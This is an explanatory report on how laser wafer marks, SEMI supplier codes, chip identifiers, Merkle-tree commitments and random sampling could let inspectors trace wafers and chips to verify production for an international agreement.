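Barcodesoft's *SEMI T7 Data Matrix Back Surface Marking*, a page for marking software, describes a pattern of dots with 8 rows and 32 columns, measuring 1 by 4 millimetres. It holds 12 characters, of which eight identify the wafer, two identify the supplier, and two are check characters that reveal most misreadings. About half of the pattern is error-correcting data, so a reader can recover the number even if some dots have worn away. Eight letters or digits give each supplier 2.8 trillion combinations, so no supplier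 needs to use a number twice.

Some wafers also carry human-readable characters. *SEMI Wafer Marking Specifications*, from the manual for a Cognex wafer reader, describes a 12-character string as optional on 300mm wafers. SEMI's M12 (2023) covers serial numbers of this kind, which are used to look up the wafer's properties in a database. SEMI's M13 (2023) covers a longer code that also gives the approximate resistivity, the dopant and the crystal's orientation. According to Nguyen, in *Major Revision to Specification for Alphanumeric Marking of Silicon Wafers*, suppliers and users were unsure why both standards existed, and a SEMI task force planned in 2020 to merge them. SEMI instead issued new editions of both in 2023. SEMI's M1 (2018), the general wafer specification, refers to all three marking standards and to another for box labels.

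SEMI's *List of Wafer Supplier Identification Codes* (2026) contains almost 250 two-letter codes. Many belong to a single plant, so the code can narrow down where a wafer came from. For example, Shin-Etsu's Shirakawa plant has the code JK and its Taiwanese business has TR. Eswin has EW, and NSIG's 300mm subsidiary, Zing Semiconductor, has ZS. Reclaim companies such as RS Technologies (RX) have codes too.

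SEMI maintains the list of company codes but relies on companies to request changes, and some of the companies on it no longer exist. Hangzhou Lion does not appear under that name, though it may use a subsidiary's code. A treaty would therefore need its own register, linking each code to a plant that inspectors have visited.

Chinese wafers should fit into the same register because *YS/T 986-2014*, a 2014 standard from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, adopted an earlier edition of M12 unchanged, including its reference to SEMI's supplier codes.

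### One wafer from crystal to chip

A wafer maker numbers each crystal and each wafer sliced from it, and its database links each wafer to its crystal. It can laser-mark the wafers very early, before etching and polishing them. Optics.org's *30-mm wafer marking system shipped* (2002) reports that Shin-Etsu bought a laser to do this on its 300mm pilot line. The machine could mark 200 wafers an hour, or 1.6 million in a year of 8,000 working hours.

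A mark made that early has to be deep enough to survive polishing. Silicon Valley Microelectronics (SVM) offers "soft" marks 1 to 5 micrometres deep and "hard" marks 5 to 100 micrometres deep. Shallow dots can be legible. *Laser marking micro ID for wafer identification* (Zhang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) describes dots between 0.3 and 3.8 micrometres deep and reports an average camera read rate of 100 per cent on codes measuring 3.88 by 0.65 millimetres.

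After the final polish, the maker measures the wafer, stores the results under its number, packs it in a sealed box with 24 others and records which fab receives the box.

When the fab starts processing the wafers, it groups them into a production lot and gives each one a lot number and a wafer number, usually from 1 to 25. Only the fab's production database links these numbers to the supplier's number. Nikon, which sells an instrument for checking fresh marks, says that fabs need to read wafer numbers at hundreds of steps to confirm they have the right wafer, and that processing gradually wears the marks away.

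Once the circuits are complete, the fab tests each chip and writes a permanent identifier into it while it is still part of the wafer. A packaging plant then thins the wafer by grinding its back, which destroys the supplier's mark, and cuts the wafer into chips. Some fabs put another number on the front so that the packaging plant can still tell the wafers apart. After cutting, only the chips' own identifiers remain, and linking them to the supplier's number requires the fab's database.

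The mark disappears sooner on logic chips with power wiring on the back, because the fab grinds away most of the original wafer before finishing the chips. An inspector might then find only the number of the second wafer bonded to the original.

### Identifiers inside chips

The identifier in a chip, which usually gives its wafer lot, wafer number and position, is often called an electronic chip ID, or ECID. Nvidia's code in U-Boot (2022), an open-source program that starts up computers, shows the format for some of the company's older Tegra processors:

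| Field | Bits | Number of possible values |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Chip type | 4 | 16 |
| Vendor | 4 | 16 |
| Fab | 6 | 64 |
| Lot | 26 | 67 million |
| Wafer | 6 | 64 |
| Horizontal position | 9 | 512 |
| Vertical position | 9 | 512 |

None of these fields holds the wafer maker's number. Newer chips may store more data. NVIDIA's *System ECID Information* describes a 512-bit identifier in its automotive processors and a function that returns it in scrambled form. An inspector could not read a lot number from the scrambled identifier but could compare it with a list of identifiers scrambled in the same way.

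Huawei's processors have identifiers too. *Interface List*, part of the software documentation for the Ascend 950, includes a function that fetches the chip's die ID, and openUBMC's *Get Chip DIEID Info* (2025) gives a command for doing the same on chips from Huawei's design company, HiSilicon. Neither explains whether the ID contains a lot and wafer number. SC Media describes such identifiers as "far from universal", though they are more common in complex processors.

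The tools for reading one cost less than $250 for chips that follow a 2013 standard, according to IEEE-USA InSight, a magazine for American engineers. An inspector needs access to test pins on the circuit board but does not have to open the chip's package.

Changing an identifier is much harder, because the fuses that store it cannot be restored once blown. Cankaya explains that an attacker could spoil a number by blowing more fuses, but could not freely choose a new one without opening the package and rebuilding tiny circuits with an ion beam. This protects the number only after the fab has written it, so a fab that wants to deceive inspectors can write a false number from the start.

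### Cankaya's proposal for TSMC

Cankaya wants TSMC to make its record of chip identifiers tamper-evident now, before anyone has a strong reason to dispute it. He worries about smuggling, secret data centres, and employees who might alter the database. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of secrets about its 2nm process.

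TSMC would build a Merkle tree from its chip records. A computer would turn each chip's record into a digital fingerprint, called a hash, then hash the hashes in pairs and repeat until one hash, the root, is left. Each time TSMC added a batch of chips, it would publish only the new root, not the number of chips in the batch.

If an inspector later asked about a particular chip, TSMC would reveal that chip's record and one hash from each level of the tree, which is 24 hashes for 10 million chips. The inspector could then recalculate the root and compare it with the published one. TSMC should add a random number to each record before hashing it, because identifiers follow a regular format and an outsider could otherwise guess likely ones and test them against the revealed hashes.

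The method would cost very little and would prevent TSMC from secretly changing its record after committing to it, but it cannot prove that the record was complete to begin with. Cankaya considers the worry about a false original record contrived, because TSMC would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them. That argument is persuasive for chips TSMC has already made, but less so for future production at SMIC, where a government planning to evade an agreement could leave chips out of the record from the first day.

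Wafer makers could use the same method. If Shin-Etsu published a root each day for the wafers it had shipped, China would not have to trust Japan to leave the delivery records unaltered.

### Joining wafer marks to chip identifiers

With both sets of records, an inspector could read a processor in a data centre, look up its lot and wafer in the fab's database, find the blank's number there, and ask the wafer maker where it sent that blank. Several kinds of mismatch would need an explanation:

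| What the inspector finds | Possible explanations |
| --- | --- |
| No declared fab has a record of the chip's lot | A hidden fab, or a declared one that omitted production |
| The supplier sent the blank to a different fab | An undeclared transfer or a recording error |
| The fab had reported the wafer as scrapped | Hidden production, or a few good chips saved from a bad wafer |
| Two chips have the same position on the same wafer | A false or copied identifier |
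| Two production wafers have the same supplier number | A reclaimed wafer or a copied mark |

The processor's identifier would cover only the processor. The memory beside it comes from other wafers and usually from another company's fab, so inspectors would need separate records for the memory.

Lot numbers might also give a rough estimate of output without the fab's help. Allied statisticians estimated German tank production this way in the Second World War. If a fab numbers its lots consecutively from 1, and the highest number in a sample of k lots is m, then

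> total lots ≈ m(1 + 1/k) − 1

If inspectors find chips from 50 lots and the highest number is 4,080, the fab has probably started about 4,160 lots, or 104,000 wafers. A fab could defeat this estimate by numbering its lots out of order, and the Tegra format leaves plenty of room to do so.

Inspectors could also start with a blank's number from the wafer maker and ask the fab what became of it. This is the better way to catch diversion, because a diverted wafer is missing from where it should be. Suppose Chinese fabs declare a stock of 6 million unused wafers, but 67,000 of those are in a secret fab. If inspectors choose 300 numbers at random from the declared stock and ask to see the wafers, they have a 97 per cent chance of asking for at least one that is missing.

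Used wafers are much harder to trace. The fab could name the chips that came from a wafer, but those chips may already be in phones around the world. If a test wafer broke, the fab may have only a box of fragments. A state diverting wafers would probably report them in whichever category inspectors found hardest to check.

The industry already has some of the standards that a joined record would need. SEMI's T23 provides for an identifier that follows a chip through manufacturing to the final product, and is meant for materials suppliers as well as chip companies. SEMI says companies' unwillingness to share information about devices previously hindered tracing. Companies may still resist any requirement to share it. In comments on a NIST traceability document, SIA (2025) asked NIST to avoid even well-meaning efforts that could add requirements and compliance costs for SIA's members.

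### A sampling check

Inspectors do not have to read every wafer in a fab to find out whether many are missing from the register. If a fraction p of the wafers are unregistered and inspectors read n at random, the chance of finding at least one is

> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of wafers are unregistered and inspectors read 300, the chance of reading at least one unregistered wafer is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95.1 per cent. The result hardly depends on the size of the fab, as long as the fab holds many more wafers than the inspectors read. The table applies the calculation to the earlier example of a line that starts 50,000 wafers a month and has 150,000 in production.

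| Unregistered share | Unregistered wafers in the fab | Chance that 300 readings find one | Readings needed for 95% |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 5% | 7,500 | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 1,500 | 95% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 750 | 78% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 150 | 26% | 2,995 |

The wafers have to be a random sample, because a fab would probably keep unregistered wafers together in the same boxes. If 1 per cent of boxes contained only unregistered wafers, the more convenient method of opening 12 boxes and reading all 25 wafers in each would find one of those boxes only 11 per cent of the time. Reading one wafer from each of 300 boxes would bring the chance back to 95 per cent. htt's *New WaferReaderDivision Brochure is out!* describes a machine for 200mm wafers that reads 25 within a minute. With a similar machine for 300mm wafers, checking 300 boxes would take about five hours, plus the time to fetch each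 box from the fab's automated storage.

A check could find no unregistered wafers even if a small programme exists. At a fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month, one per cent of production is 6,000 wafers a year, enough logic dies for about 90,000 B200-type accelerators. Repeating the check makes detection more likely: if 0.1 per cent of the wafers are always unregistered, 12 monthly visits with 300 readings each have a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one. The visits would have to be unannounced, or the fab could move the unregistered wafers out beforehand.

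Clerical errors would cause false alarms. If they left one legitimate wafer in every thousand off the register, inspectors would find an apparently unregistered wafer on 26 per cent of visits. They should therefore read the mark again and check the supplier's records before accusing anyone. If several unregistered wafers have consecutive numbers, the cause may be a missing delivery note rather than a secret supply.

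### How far inspectors can trust the marks

Marks help with logistics and were not designed to resist tampering by a hostile government. Polishing or grinding can remove a mark, and a laser can write a new one. The check characters detect misreadings but not forgeries, because anyone with the standard can calculate them.

A copied mark would pass a simple check against the register because its number is genuine. Inspectors might still notice that the original wafer belongs to another fab or has already been made into chips. If the original and the copy were in the same fab, random sampling would be unlikely to expose them. With 1,500 copied numbers among 150,000 wafers, a sample of 300 would have only about a 0.6 per cent chance of including both a copy and its original. The fab's own machines read every wafer, so a complete log from them would show duplicates at once, provided inspectors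 could trust it.

A wafer's physical properties are harder to copy than its laser mark. The supplier's database contains each new wafer's thickness, resistivity and flatness, so inspectors could remeasure some unused wafers and compare the results with the database. This would work only until the fab started building on the wafers.

Reclaim removes silicon from the surface and may erase the mark. A soft mark 3 micrometres deep could disappear the first time a company repolishes the back, while a hard mark of 60 micrometres might survive several cycles. GINECHIP, which sells marking services, says a reclaimed wafer that returns to production needs a new identifier linked to its history. If the reclaim company doesn't pass that link to the register, one blank will appear as two. Inspectors would therefore need the old and new numbers from every reclaim plant, including those inside fabs.

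Reading laser marks at declared fabs cannot reveal wafers that go straight from an undeclared wafer plant to an undeclared fab. Chips made from those wafers might later appear in a declared data centre, with identifiers that match no fab's record, but a state would more likely keep them in a secret data centre.

Marks would be more useful if intelligence or a whistleblower led inspectors to the secret fab itself. Its machines would probably still need a number on each wafer to track production. If the state had left the original marks in place, inspectors could read a few wafers and learn which company made them and which declared fab had received them.
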